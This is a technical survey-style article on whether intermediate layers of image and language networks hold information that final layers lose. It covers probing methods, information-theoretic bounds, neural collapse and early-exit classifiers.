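# Whether intermediate layers of deep networks hold usable knowledge that final layers discard

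## What it means for a network to know something and lose it

A deep neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. An image classifier takes in the pixels of a photograph and returns a label such as "lion". Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, and the last layer turns its list into the label. Researchers can record the numbers from any layer and fit a small classifier to them. When they do this with an earlier layer, the small classifier sometimes correctly labels an image that the whole network gets wrong. Some researchers have concluded that intermediate layers hold knowledge that the final layers discard. Whether they are right depends on what counts as knowledge and how researchers read it out of a layer.

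### From pixels to an answer

A network with n layers is a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x))), where x is the input. Layer k's outputs for a given input are its activations, and together they form the network's representation of the input at that depth. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, starts from 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. Its last block of layers produces a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at every point, and averaging over the grid leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole image. These make up the final hidden layer, the last representation before the answer.

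For each class, the output classifier computes a score by taking a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers and adding a constant. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the network outputs the class with the highest probability. This classifier is linear, meaning that the boundary between any two classes is flat. It can therefore succeed only if the earlier layers have arranged the images so that flat boundaries separate the classes, a property called linear separability.

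For each labelled training example, a loss function measures how little probability the output gave to the correct class, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in every layer to lower that loss. No term in the loss specifies what the intermediate representations should look like. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that any separability in the intermediate layers is a by-product of optimizing the final output. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, also observe that standard training aims only at the accuracy of the final prediction. A later layer therefore need not preserve a distinction that an earlier layer had made easy to read, as long as the loss on the training examples keeps falling.

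### Reading a layer with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on one layer's activations while the network itself stays frozen. Alain and Bengio used linear probes, which have the same form as the output classifier. The researcher passes labelled images through the trained network, stores the activations hₖ at layer k, and fits a weight matrix W and a vector of constants b so that softmax(Whₖ + b) predicts the labels as well as possible. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on images not used in the fitting. The fitting problem is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one, so a poor score is unlikely to come from bad luck in training the probe.

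Large layers are impractical to probe in full. Early layers of an image network can have millions of activations, and a probe on all of them would be larger than the network itself. For the image network Inception v3, Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 randomly chosen activations per probe. They concede that this treats layers unequally, since 1,000 activations represent a layer of about 4,000 far better than a layer of 426,320.

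A nearest-neighbour probe, or k-NN probe, has no weights to fit. The researcher stores each training image's representation at the chosen layer, together with its label. For a new image, the probe finds the k closest stored representations and returns their most common label. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, set k to 30 and found that the exact value hardly mattered. Some versions give closer neighbours' votes more weight, as in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), where k = 20 worked best.

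Unlike a k-NN probe, a linear probe can learn to ignore activations that have nothing to do with the class. A k-NN probe therefore scores well only where images of the same class already lie near one another. A layer may do well on one probe and badly on the other, so it is unsafe to compare a linear probe's score at one layer with a k-NN probe's score at another.

### Accuracy usually rises with depth

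Alain and Bengio placed a probe after each of the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, and found that the error fell almost steadily with depth. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time, barely better than guessing. The error was 94% after the first block, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point, between the seventh and eighth blocks. Inception v3 showed the same smooth improvement. The training objective did not require this regularity, and Alain and Bengio called it surprising.

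Later results from k-NN probes agree. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) reports that k-NN accuracy rose with depth in every model and on every dataset. It rose gradually in convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, while in vision transformers it rose steeply at first and then hardly at all.

Against this background, an intermediate layer that outperforms the output is an anomaly that needs explaining. Kaya and colleagues reported an early example after attaching classifiers to intermediate layers of four frozen networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. In VGG-16, the last of these classifiers reached 59.3% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the network's own output. The margin was narrow, and in the other three networks the best intermediate classifier was 1.0 to 5.7 points less accurate than the output.

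Average accuracy can rise steadily through a network, however, even if later layers misclassify some images that an earlier layer had right. Over the last block of ResNet-50, the probe error fell from 39% to 31%. The block could have produced those figures by correcting eight images in every hundred and losing none, or by correcting twelve and losing four. Most claims about discarded knowledge concern the lost images, or special datasets in which they are common.

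### Three readings of one network

Suppose a network misclassifies an image, but a probe on an intermediate layer classifies it correctly. The error could come from the output classifier or from the layers between it and the probed layer. Telling these apart requires a third measurement, from a new probe on the final hidden layer.

Suppose a network's output is right on 70% of a test set, while a new linear probe on the final hidden layer reaches 85%. The final hidden layer still holds the information needed for the higher accuracy, but the output classifier fails to use it. If a probe on an intermediate layer also reaches 85%, the later layers haven't reduced what a linear probe can recover, and replacing the output classifier is enough to regain the missing accuracy. Only if the intermediate probe does better, reaching, say, 92%, have the later layers made some information harder for a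 linear probe to extract. Many studies report accuracy for the output and an intermediate probe but don't probe the final hidden layer, so their results cannot distinguish these two cases.

On ordinary data, the network's output and the new probe normally agree. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, fitted k-NN, logistic regression (a linear probe) and a support vector machine (also linear) to the final hidden layer of several image networks. All three matched the network's test accuracy, and in the deeper networks they also gave the same label as the network on nearly every image. A large gap between the output and a new probe is therefore unusual, and it often means the probe learned from different examples than the network did.

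A fair comparison between layers uses the same kind of probe on each and trains both probes on the same examples. A researcher who tries sixteen intermediate layers on the test set and reports only the best one biases the comparison toward intermediate layers, because the best score may be partly luck. "Harder to read" means harder for that kind of probe, since a more powerful one might still recover the answer from the final hidden layer. The theory of usable information formalizes this dependence on the probe. With language models, researchers often use the logit lens, which needs no new probe because it applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer.

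### What the probe learns for itself

A probe may score well because the network has sorted the inputs by class, or because the probe has learned to do the sorting from its own training labels. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an online introduction to the problem, compares the network to a camera. One can train an excellent classifier on a camera's pictures, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

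In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check using ELMo, a language model whose layers produce a representation for each word in a sentence. The real task was to tag each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these arbitrary pairings in advance, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

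A linear probe on ELMo's first layer tagged 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task's random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer had almost the same accuracy on the real tags, 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's success on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo because it could have memorised most of the answers, which is a good reason to prefer simple probes.

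Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was lower on the first layer, 26.0 against 31.4. The difference in accuracy therefore may not mean that the second layer loses grammatical information. Hewitt and Liang suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that the probe instead exploits word identity, which is easier to recover from the first layer because that layer is closer to the input. The same doubt applies whenever an early layer beats a late one by a small margin.

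Control tasks also have limits. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of probing, notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them. Photographs in a test set do not recur the way words do, so there is nothing to attach a fixed random label to. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures the probe alone, because a probe that other checks had marked as the most selective scored 74.48% on a control task. If a representation makes word identity easy to recover, it is partly responsible for the memorising.

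Researchers have since adapted the idea. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns a random label to each position in a language model's written reasoning. All the internal states at that position share the label, so a control probe can succeed only by recovering the position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead shuffles the real labels across sequences. On a task with two equally likely answers, its control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real probes scored almost 100%.

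A more general check is to run the same probe on a network with random weights, since probes can do well even there. In a small untrained network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw the probe error drop from 8% at the input to 2% a few layers later. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that detected the sentiment of film reviews at better than chance from a language model with random weights. An intermediate layer should be credited only with the probe's improvement over such a baseline.

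Even a probe that passes every check may not show that the network uses the information the probe found. Belinkov cites experiments in which researchers erased a property from a model's representations. High probe accuracy beforehand did not reliably predict a drop in the model's performance. Saying that a network "knows" the right answer at layer four therefore means only that a simple probe can extract the answer from that layer.

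### Four tests for discarded knowledge

The claim that a network holds usable knowledge and then discards it combines four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The information is present at the intermediate layer.
2. A simple reader can extract it, and does clearly better than the same reader on a random network or on control labels.
3. The same kind of reader, trained on the same examples, does worse at the final hidden layer.
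4. Someone who does not already know the right answers can exploit the difference.

The first is very easy to meet, since even the raw pixels contain the answer. Studies most often leave out the fourth. Oracle accuracy, the share of images that at least one layer gets right, is easy to compute, but reaching it in practice would require knowing which layer to trust for each new image.

An experiment by Baldock and colleagues shows that the third and fourth tests can give very different results. They trained 250 copies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, leaving out a random tenth of the pictures each time. For every picture they recorded the prediction depth, the layer from which all further k-NN probes agree with the network's output. They averaged this depth separately over the networks that had trained on the picture and those that had not. They then picked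 the 100 pictures that came closest to having a late average depth when left out of training and an early one when included. On these pictures the networks were right 25% of the time, while a k-NN probe at layer 4 was right 98% of the time. The probes' predictions changed from the correct class in early layers to a wrong one in later layers.

Much of the jump comes from how the pictures were selected. A network nearly always gives the correct label for a picture it has trained on, so an early depth in that condition means the picture's neighbours in the early layers already had the correct label. Choosing such pictures nearly guarantees that an early probe will do well on them. Nobody can compute the second depth for a new photograph, because that requires training a network on the photograph with its correct label. Always answering from layer 4 would need no labels, but it would apply to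 every picture, including those that only the later layers get right.

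## Theory: what later layers can and cannot destroy

In the strict sense, a layer discards information about an answer when no method can recover that information afterwards. In a looser sense, it discards information when it makes the answer harder to read. Mathematicians have proved that standard language models almost never discard information in the strict sense. Image networks can, but much of what they seem to lose may only have become harder to read.

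### Information cannot grow with depth

Let Y be the correct label and hₗ the activations at layer l. The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(Y | hₗ) is the uncertainty that remains once hₗ is known. The difference, I(Y; hₗ) = H(Y) − H(Y | hₗ), is the mutual information between the layer and the label. In a plain layered network, each layer depends on the input only through the layer before it, so

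I(Y; hₗ₊₁) ≤ I(Y; hₗ).

The data processing inequality implies that hₗ is at least as informative as hₗ₊₁, because hₗ₊₁ can be computed from hₗ. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) applies the inequality to each layer and describes training as making the input more compatible with the target, at the risk of losing relevant information.

The inequality holds only if hₗ includes everything that the network passes forward, because a connection that skips layer l can carry information around it. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer has a separate list of numbers, called a state, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A token's state can draw on the states of other tokens, so the last token's state can gain information from one layer to the next even though the full set of states cannot.

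How, then, can probe accuracy rise with depth, as it did in ResNet-50? The inequality concerns an ideal reader who knows all the true probabilities, whereas a probe has to learn from a limited number of examples. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, studied the difference for two classes of points scattered around two centres in d dimensions. Their classifier estimates each centre from N labelled examples and assigns a new point to the nearer one. Its error is approximately

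Q( √S / √(1 + (d/2S + 1)/N + d/(4SN²)) ),

where S measures how well separated the classes are and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Removing dimensions that don't separate the classes lowers d and leaves S alone, which reduces the error for any finite N. With S = 4 and 100 examples per class, for instance, going from 1,000 dimensions to 100 cuts the error from 9.2% to 3.0%. The ideal reader's error is 2.3% in both cases. A later layer can help a probe in the same way, by removing variation unrelated to the label.

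Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Layer Mystery of VLA*, trained robot controllers that each read one layer of a frozen model for images and text. They tried every layer of three such models on two sets of simulated tasks. The best layer was neither the first nor the last in any of the six combinations of model and task set, whereas no layer could beat the first if only the amount of information mattered. In one 28-layer model, controllers reading layer 11 succeeded on 64.4% of tasks, compared with 39.6% for the last layer. They picked the best layer by the same success rates they reported, which favours it somewhat, but a 25-point gap is too large to be luck alone.

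They also proved that several layers together hold exactly the same information as the shallowest of them. Even so, controllers that read several layers beat those that read only the shallowest in about half of 54 comparisons. Any benefit from the deeper layers must therefore have come from presenting the same information in a more convenient form.

### Language models keep the whole prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that text-generating transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts always produce different final-layer states at the last token. The model uses this state to predict the next token. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and smooth (real-analytic) building blocks. It also assumes that the initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous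 distribution and that training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's weights. Because this function is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing in. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. They then show that gradient descent can reshape the distribution of possible weights but cannot give that set positive probability. Since the number of prompts is finite, every pair of different prompts has different states with probability one, for all pairs at once.

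Someone could still build a model that breaks the rule, for example by giving two tokens the same starting representation. The proof also doesn't cover rounding or non-smooth functions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to the last token's state at every layer.

Both studies looked for collisions, meaning two prompts with the same state. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts per layer and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. Activations also grow with depth, so the larger distance doesn't mean that later layers separate prompts better. When von Strauss corrected for that growth in Llama and Qwen models, the separation stayed roughly constant across layers. Rounding the activations to 8 bits produced no collisions, but rounding them to 4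 bits produced a modest number, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after rounding the weights to 4 bits, which is a milder change because the activations can still take many values.

Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from hidden states, using an algorithm called SIPIT. It starts at the first position and runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It then fixes that token and moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour. SIPIT needs the states at all positions of a layer. The last state alone identifies the prompt in principle, but they leave finding an efficient way to recover the prompt from it for future work.

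Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered prompts from GPT-2's last layer by a different method, again using the states at every position. For each position, they adjusted an artificial token representation by gradient descent until it produced nearly the right state, then looked for the closest real tokens. This recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and allowing more steps and more candidate tokens raised the figure to 97.5%. Most failures involved common function words, whose representations lie close together. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered all the prompts and was at least 27 times faster.

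In such models, "discarding" an answer cannot mean erasing it. The first of the four tests, whether the information is present, is therefore almost useless for them. A prompt that states a hard mathematical problem determines the solution, so a state that identifies the prompt contains the solution in Shannon's sense, even if the model cannot solve the problem. SIPIT recovers the prompt by running the whole model repeatedly, but someone would still have to solve the problem.

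### Image networks can erase information

The theorem does not cover image networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which replace every negative number with zero. Adding the outputs of two such units, max(0, x) + max(0, −x), gives the absolute value of x. If the next layer receives only this sum, x = 3 and x = −3 give it the same input. If the label depends on the sign of x, no classifier that uses only the later layer can recover the label.

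*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) gives a general account of this kind of loss. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and acts as a simple linear map, plus a constant, within each. If Π is the region containing an input and T is the list of activations that the input produces at some layer, then

I(Y; T) = I(Y; Π) + I(Y; T | Π) − I(Y; Π | T).

The first term is the information the region gives about the label, and the second is the information the activations add within a region. The last term is the information lost to folding, which is positive when different regions produce the same activations but have different label probabilities at those activations.

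Such losses are hard to measure in a real network. Standard estimates of mutual information depend on choices such as the width of the bins used to group activations, and in deep networks the resulting bias can be larger than the effect being measured. Using the regions avoids these choices, but in a large network almost every image falls in a region of its own, so the estimate of I(Y; Π) approaches its maximum whether or not the network has learned anything. A low probe score at a late layer is therefore weak evidence of erasure.

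### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the ideal reader with a limited one. They begin with a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f takes a representation h and assigns probabilities to the possible labels. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is

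H_V(Y | h) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[h](Y)],

the lowest average loss that any permitted predictor can reach. H_V(Y) is the corresponding figure for predictors that do not see h. The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in loss:

I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h).

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality holds, but the inequality can fail when V is restricted. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher it. But it has almost no usable information for a reader who can only analyse ordinary language, so decrypting it creates usable information for that reader.

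The third test for discarded knowledge is I_V(hₗ → Y) > I_V(h_L → Y), where h_L is the final hidden layer and V is the same for both. The result depends on V. A reader that can run the network's remaining layers can do at least as well at layer l as at the final layer, and a reader that can undo those layers would do equally well at both. Which layer is better is an open question only for readers that are between these extremes or weaker.

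### A worked example: shape and colour

Suppose images vary in shape, s, and colour, c, each equal to +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. An early layer holds the pair (s, c), and a linear probe can read the shape from it perfectly. A later layer holds the single number c + 0.01s.

| Colour c | Shape s | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.01 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.99 |
| +1 | −1 | +0.99 |
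| +1 | +1 | +1.01 |

All four values differ, so the later layer still contains one full bit of information about shape, and a decoder with cuts at −1, 0 and 1 can recover it without error. But a linear probe on a single number has only one cut. Because the shapes alternate along the line, any single cut misclassifies at least one of the four combinations, so accuracy cannot exceed 75%.

An ordinary probe would do even worse, because researchers usually fit probes to minimise logistic loss rather than maximise accuracy. By symmetry, the loss is lowest when the cut is at zero, which separates the colours but gets the shape right only half the time. For such probes, the usable information about shape falls from 1 bit at the early layer to about 0.00007 bits at the later one.

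Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, added to the later value, can represent all the other ways images differ. Even a reader who knows the colour then has to detect a shift of 0.01 in either direction, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The best possible guess of the shape is right about 54% of the time. The later layer has now destroyed information in the strict sense, since its mutual information with shape is less than 0.01 bits.

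Shrinking a signal does not by itself stop a linear probe from reading it. If the later layer had held the pair (c, 0.01s), a linear probe could have multiplied the second number by 100 and read the shape perfectly. A linear probe fails when the shrunken signal lies in the same direction as something larger. A k-NN probe cannot reweight the numbers, so it would fail on that pair as soon as unrelated variation much exceeded 0.01.

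### Why training shrinks some distinctions

A network trained only to name colours gains nothing from keeping shape easy to read. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to such distinctions when training continues after the network classifies essentially all its training images correctly. In three types of image network and on seven datasets, they observed four changes in the final hidden layer, which they called neural collapse:

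- The representations of training images in the same class converge on their average, the class mean.
- The class means become equally long and equally far apart when measured from their common centre. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), or −1/9 for ten classes.
- The output classifier's weights line up with the class means.
- The output becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

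If the first change ran to completion, the final hidden layer would contain only the training label of each training image. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the best solutions for these networks are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation gets tighter as the networks get deeper. The proof applies to solutions that achieve the lowest possible value of the training objective, which training may not reach in practice.

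In practice, the small variation that remains can carry a lot of information. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels. The final hidden layer's activations collapsed into five clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters matching the original classes. Yang and colleagues separated these with a clustering method that uses no labels, then trained a linear probe on the resulting groups. The probe identified the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy on test images, close to a network trained on all ten labels. They still needed the true labels to match each group to its class.

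This is a real counterpart of the number c + 0.01s, but here the probe does better. The final hidden layer has many dimensions, so the difference between airplanes and dogs can survive in a separate direction. The finer clusters appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG. Similar classes were also harder to separate. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed within the vehicle category, while buses and trains were separate from them.

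Collapse on training images is also a poor guide to how a network handles new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse on training data did not appear on test data, and that in several settings stronger collapse in training accompanied worse test performance. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares the main body of a network with an added block, the projector, where collapse was stronger. The main body generalised better to unfamiliar data, while the projector was better at detecting such data. The related "tunnel effect", in which several late layers compress the representation, also matters mainly for data that differs in distribution from the training data.

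### Counting the patterns that layers forget

Neural collapse describes the final hidden layer but not the route to it. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, tried to count the patterns that a network gains and loses on the way. They trained a linear probe on each layer and recorded its score for the correct class while masking different parts of the input. The effect of a set S of parts is

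I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

where v(T) is the score with only the parts in T left visible. For two parts of a dog's face, this is the score with both visible, minus the two scores with one visible, plus the score with neither. If those scores are 5, 1, 1 and 0, the pair contributes 3 beyond what the eye and the nose contribute separately.

Cheng and colleagues then compared the patterns at each layer with those behind the network's output. They counted pattern strength found in both as overlap, strength found only at that layer as forgotten, and strength found only in the output as new. In image networks and in two language models trained to classify sentiment, the forgotten share of a layer's patterns usually rose through the early layers and then fell. On this account, later layers mainly remove patterns that earlier layers introduced.

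In ResNet-20, the later layers mainly removed complex patterns involving many parts of the image. In separate tests, such patterns were less likely to recur in other networks trained for the same task, and changed more when the researchers added slight noise to the input. Most of what the later layers removed was therefore of doubtful value, which favours the view that the network discards unreliable patterns rather than useful knowledge.

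The method cannot establish whether final layers discard usable knowledge, though. A pattern counts as forgotten when it stops affecting a linear score, but the layer may still contain the underlying information. The method also compares a new probe with the network's own output, so some of the apparent forgetting could come from the output classifier. The counts also don't show how often a forgotten pattern would have corrected a wrong answer.

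### Where theory predicts a gap

Training pushes the network to discard distinctions that do not help predict the training labels. On ordinary test images with the same classes as in training, the later layers should therefore lose little that matters, and a probe should usually do best near the end of the network. A probe on an intermediate layer is more likely to do best when the test depends on information that did not help in training. This could happen because the training labels were wrong, because they merged classes that the test separates, or because a feature that predicted the label in training no longer does.

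The size of any such gap has to be measured by experiment, because it depends on how small the surviving signal is compared with the other variation in the same directions, and that ratio can't be derived from these theorems for a trained network. Usable information is also an average over all inputs, so it can't be used to tell which images an earlier layer should be trusted on.

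## Classifiers attached to earlier layers, tested on ordinary images

In theory, later layers should lose little that matters when test images come from the same classes and sources as the training images. Kaya and colleagues measured the loss under those conditions in 2019, and it looked large. In some networks, a classifier attached to an earlier layer had given the correct class for up to half of the images that the final output got wrong, which the researchers called overthinking.

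### Six extra classifiers in one network

Kaya and colleagues tested four convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet-56, a wide ResNet and MobileNet) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They attached six internal classifiers to each network, at the layers closest to 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the computation in a full pass. Each classifier shrinks its layer's grids to at most 4 × 4 points and then applies a single linear layer. They called the modified network a Shallow-Deep Network.

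They trained the internal classifiers in two ways. In the frozen version, they left a finished network unchanged and trained only the internal classifiers, which therefore closely resemble linear probes. In the joint version, they trained the network and internal classifiers together from scratch, adding each internal classifier's loss to that of the final output. Joint training changes the network itself, so only the frozen version can show what an ordinary network holds in its intermediate layers.

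A network is said to overthink an image if an internal classifier already gives the correct class. Overthinking is wasteful because the remaining layers do unnecessary computation, and destructive if the final output is wrong.

Their main example was a frozen VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, whose output was right on 58.6% of the test images. The first internal classifier was right on 24%. The second was right on another 15% that the first had missed, and the next four added 14%, 6%, 8% and 4%. The output added the last 4%. For 75% of the images, then, at least one of the seven classifiers was right, and this figure is the oracle accuracy. It is 16 points higher than the output's accuracy, which means that at least one internal classifier was right on 39% of the images the output got wrong.

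The first internal classifier was the only one to label 46 of the test images correctly. The output labelled one of them, a partly peeled banana, as ice cream. Judging by a method that highlights influential parts of an image, the first classifier seems to have relied on the banana's overall shape and the output on its exposed tip. Kaya and colleagues suggest that later layers pick up fine details that are irrelevant to the class. But early classifiers make characteristic mistakes too. *Zero Time Waste* (Wołczyk, Wójcik and colleagues, 2021) shows birds that early classifiers mistook for airplanes because of the blue sky and sharp grey outlines.

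### Choosing an exit without the labels

Kaya and colleagues tried to get closer to the oracle's 75% without labels by using confidence-based early exit. The network stops at the first classifier whose highest class probability exceeds a threshold. If none does, it returns the most confident of the seven answers.

For the frozen VGG-16, the best threshold gave 60.4%, a gain of 1.8 points out of the 16 available. The last internal classifier alone reached 59.3%, so part of that gain did not require choosing between exits. Across all twelve combinations of network and dataset, the best result with exits ranged from 0.2 points below the final output to 2.7 points above it.

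The rule fails because correct internal answers tend to have low confidence when the final output is wrong. Their confidence averaged about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for other correct internal answers. A threshold low enough to accept them would also accept many wrong answers.

Wołczyk and colleagues repeated the test with the same four architectures and three datasets, again with the networks frozen. Confidence-based exits gained between 0 and 2.8 points. They then trained a combination of the internal classifiers, in which each one also receives the scores of the one before it. The combined probability of class i is proportional to

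bᵢ × p₁ᵢ^w₁ × p₂ᵢ^w₂ × …,

where pⱼᵢ is the probability that classifier j gives to class i, and the weights b and w are learned from the training images. This gained between 0.1 and 4.0 points. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 it reached 73.6%. By their own calculation, perfect use of the earlier answers would have raised accuracy from 71.5% to 82.9%. They describe this as avoiding over 60% of the mistakes, but the two accuracies imply 40%.

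The shortfall is larger on damaged images. In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-Exit Models under Common Corruptions*, Mehra, Seto and colleagues (2022) trained networks together with their six exits and tested them on images with noise, blur and similar defects. Stopping at the first correct exit would have added about 10 points of accuracy, while stopping rules that don't use the label added about 1. Stricter thresholds reduced the number of images that exited too early but increased the number that passed a correct exit and were then misclassified, so the shortfall stayed the same. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models, where later layers can override correct earlier predictions when the prompt contains misleading material.

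Early exits do better at saving computation. With joint training, VGG-16 and MobileNet matched or beat their original accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with half the computation or less. The evidence for wasteful overthinking is therefore much stronger than the evidence that destructive overthinking can be undone.

### How much of the oracle accuracy is chance?

Oracle accuracy can only rise as classifiers are added, even useless ones. Suppose six classifiers are each right on 8% of the images that the output misclassifies, independently of one another. The share of those images that at least one of them gets right is

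1 − 0.92⁶ ≈ 0.39,

the same 39% that Kaya and colleagues found for VGG-16. Their first internal classifier was in fact right on about 7% of the output's errors. The internal classifiers of one network are not independent, so the calculation doesn't describe VGG-16 exactly. But it shows that a high oracle accuracy does not require any layer that is usually right where the output is wrong.

With few classes, random guesses are often right. The table below compares the oracle gain, in percentage points, with what six random guesses per image would recover. The average errors and the shares are calculated from the accuracies that Kaya and colleagues report.

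| Dataset | Classes | Average error of the four networks | Oracle gain | Share of errors recovered | Six random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 7.5% | 4 | about 50% | 47% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 30.1% | 13 | 43% | 6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 42.0% | 14 | 33% | 3% |

On CIFAR-10, where the share is highest, random guesses would do about as well. On the other two datasets, guessing explains little of the share, so the internal classifiers must be responding to something in the images. In a related check, Mehra and colleagues compared the number of correct exits per image with a binomial distribution, and their trained networks did better than this random baseline.

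A second network trained separately is a harder baseline. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same images, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the images. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs, the two networks disagreed on nearly as many test images as either one misclassified. If their error rates are equal, each network is right on the same number of images that the other gets wrong, so the second can correct the first on at most half of the images they disagree on. In these experiments, that upper limit is 38% to 50% of the first network's errors. The true share is lower if the two networks often give different wrong answers to the same image.

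Networks that differ more in their training also differ more in their errors. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 models on ImageNet. Combining the predictions of a ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy and ALIGN with 75.5%, which were trained on different data, raised accuracy to 83.4%. *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that for any two pretrained models, each gets some images right that the other misses.

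Such results do not show that ResNet-50 once held ALIGN's knowledge and discarded it. To support the stronger claim that intermediate layers hold knowledge the final layers discard, the internal classifiers would have to correctly classify more of the images the final output gets wrong than separate networks of the same accuracy do. Kaya and colleagues did not make that comparison.

### Vision transformers

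In *Vertical Fusion*, Di Salvo, Rai and colleagues (2026) compared layers more fairly by training the same kind of small probe on every layer, including the last. They used a frozen copy of DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer with twelve layers. Across 16 datasets, at least one of the eleven earlier probes correctly classified 18% to 76% of the images that the last-layer probe misclassified.

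The lowest figure comes from ImageNet, where lucky guesses are least likely because there are 1,000 classes. The last-layer probe made 10,971 errors on 50,000 images, and the earlier probes recovered 1,964 of them, enough to raise accuracy from 78.1% to 82.0%. The probe on the eleventh layer, one before the last, recovered most of these (1,356) by itself.

The need for a baseline is clearest on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images with two classes. The probe on the first layer correctly classified 1,794 of the 4,202 images that the last layer got wrong, or 43%. With two classes, any probe that disagrees with a wrong answer is right, so random guessing would have classified about half of these images correctly.

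Di Salvo and colleagues attribute the recovered answers to redundancy, treating the layers as slightly different readings of one signal. They found more recovery on datasets where the corrections were spread evenly over the layers, and where pairs of layers gave similar scores on images they both got wrong. The number of classes alone could produce both patterns. Random guesses are right equally often at every layer, and in a two-class problem, two layers that misclassify the same image must give the same wrong answer.

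Their method works better than confidence-based exits. It joins the representations from several layers, compresses them into a short list of numbers and classifies that. Averaged over the datasets, it closed 45% of the gap between the best single layer and the oracle, without using any test labels. Some of that gain may come from using a larger classifier with more input, since combining features from several layers can produce a right answer that no single layer's probe gave.

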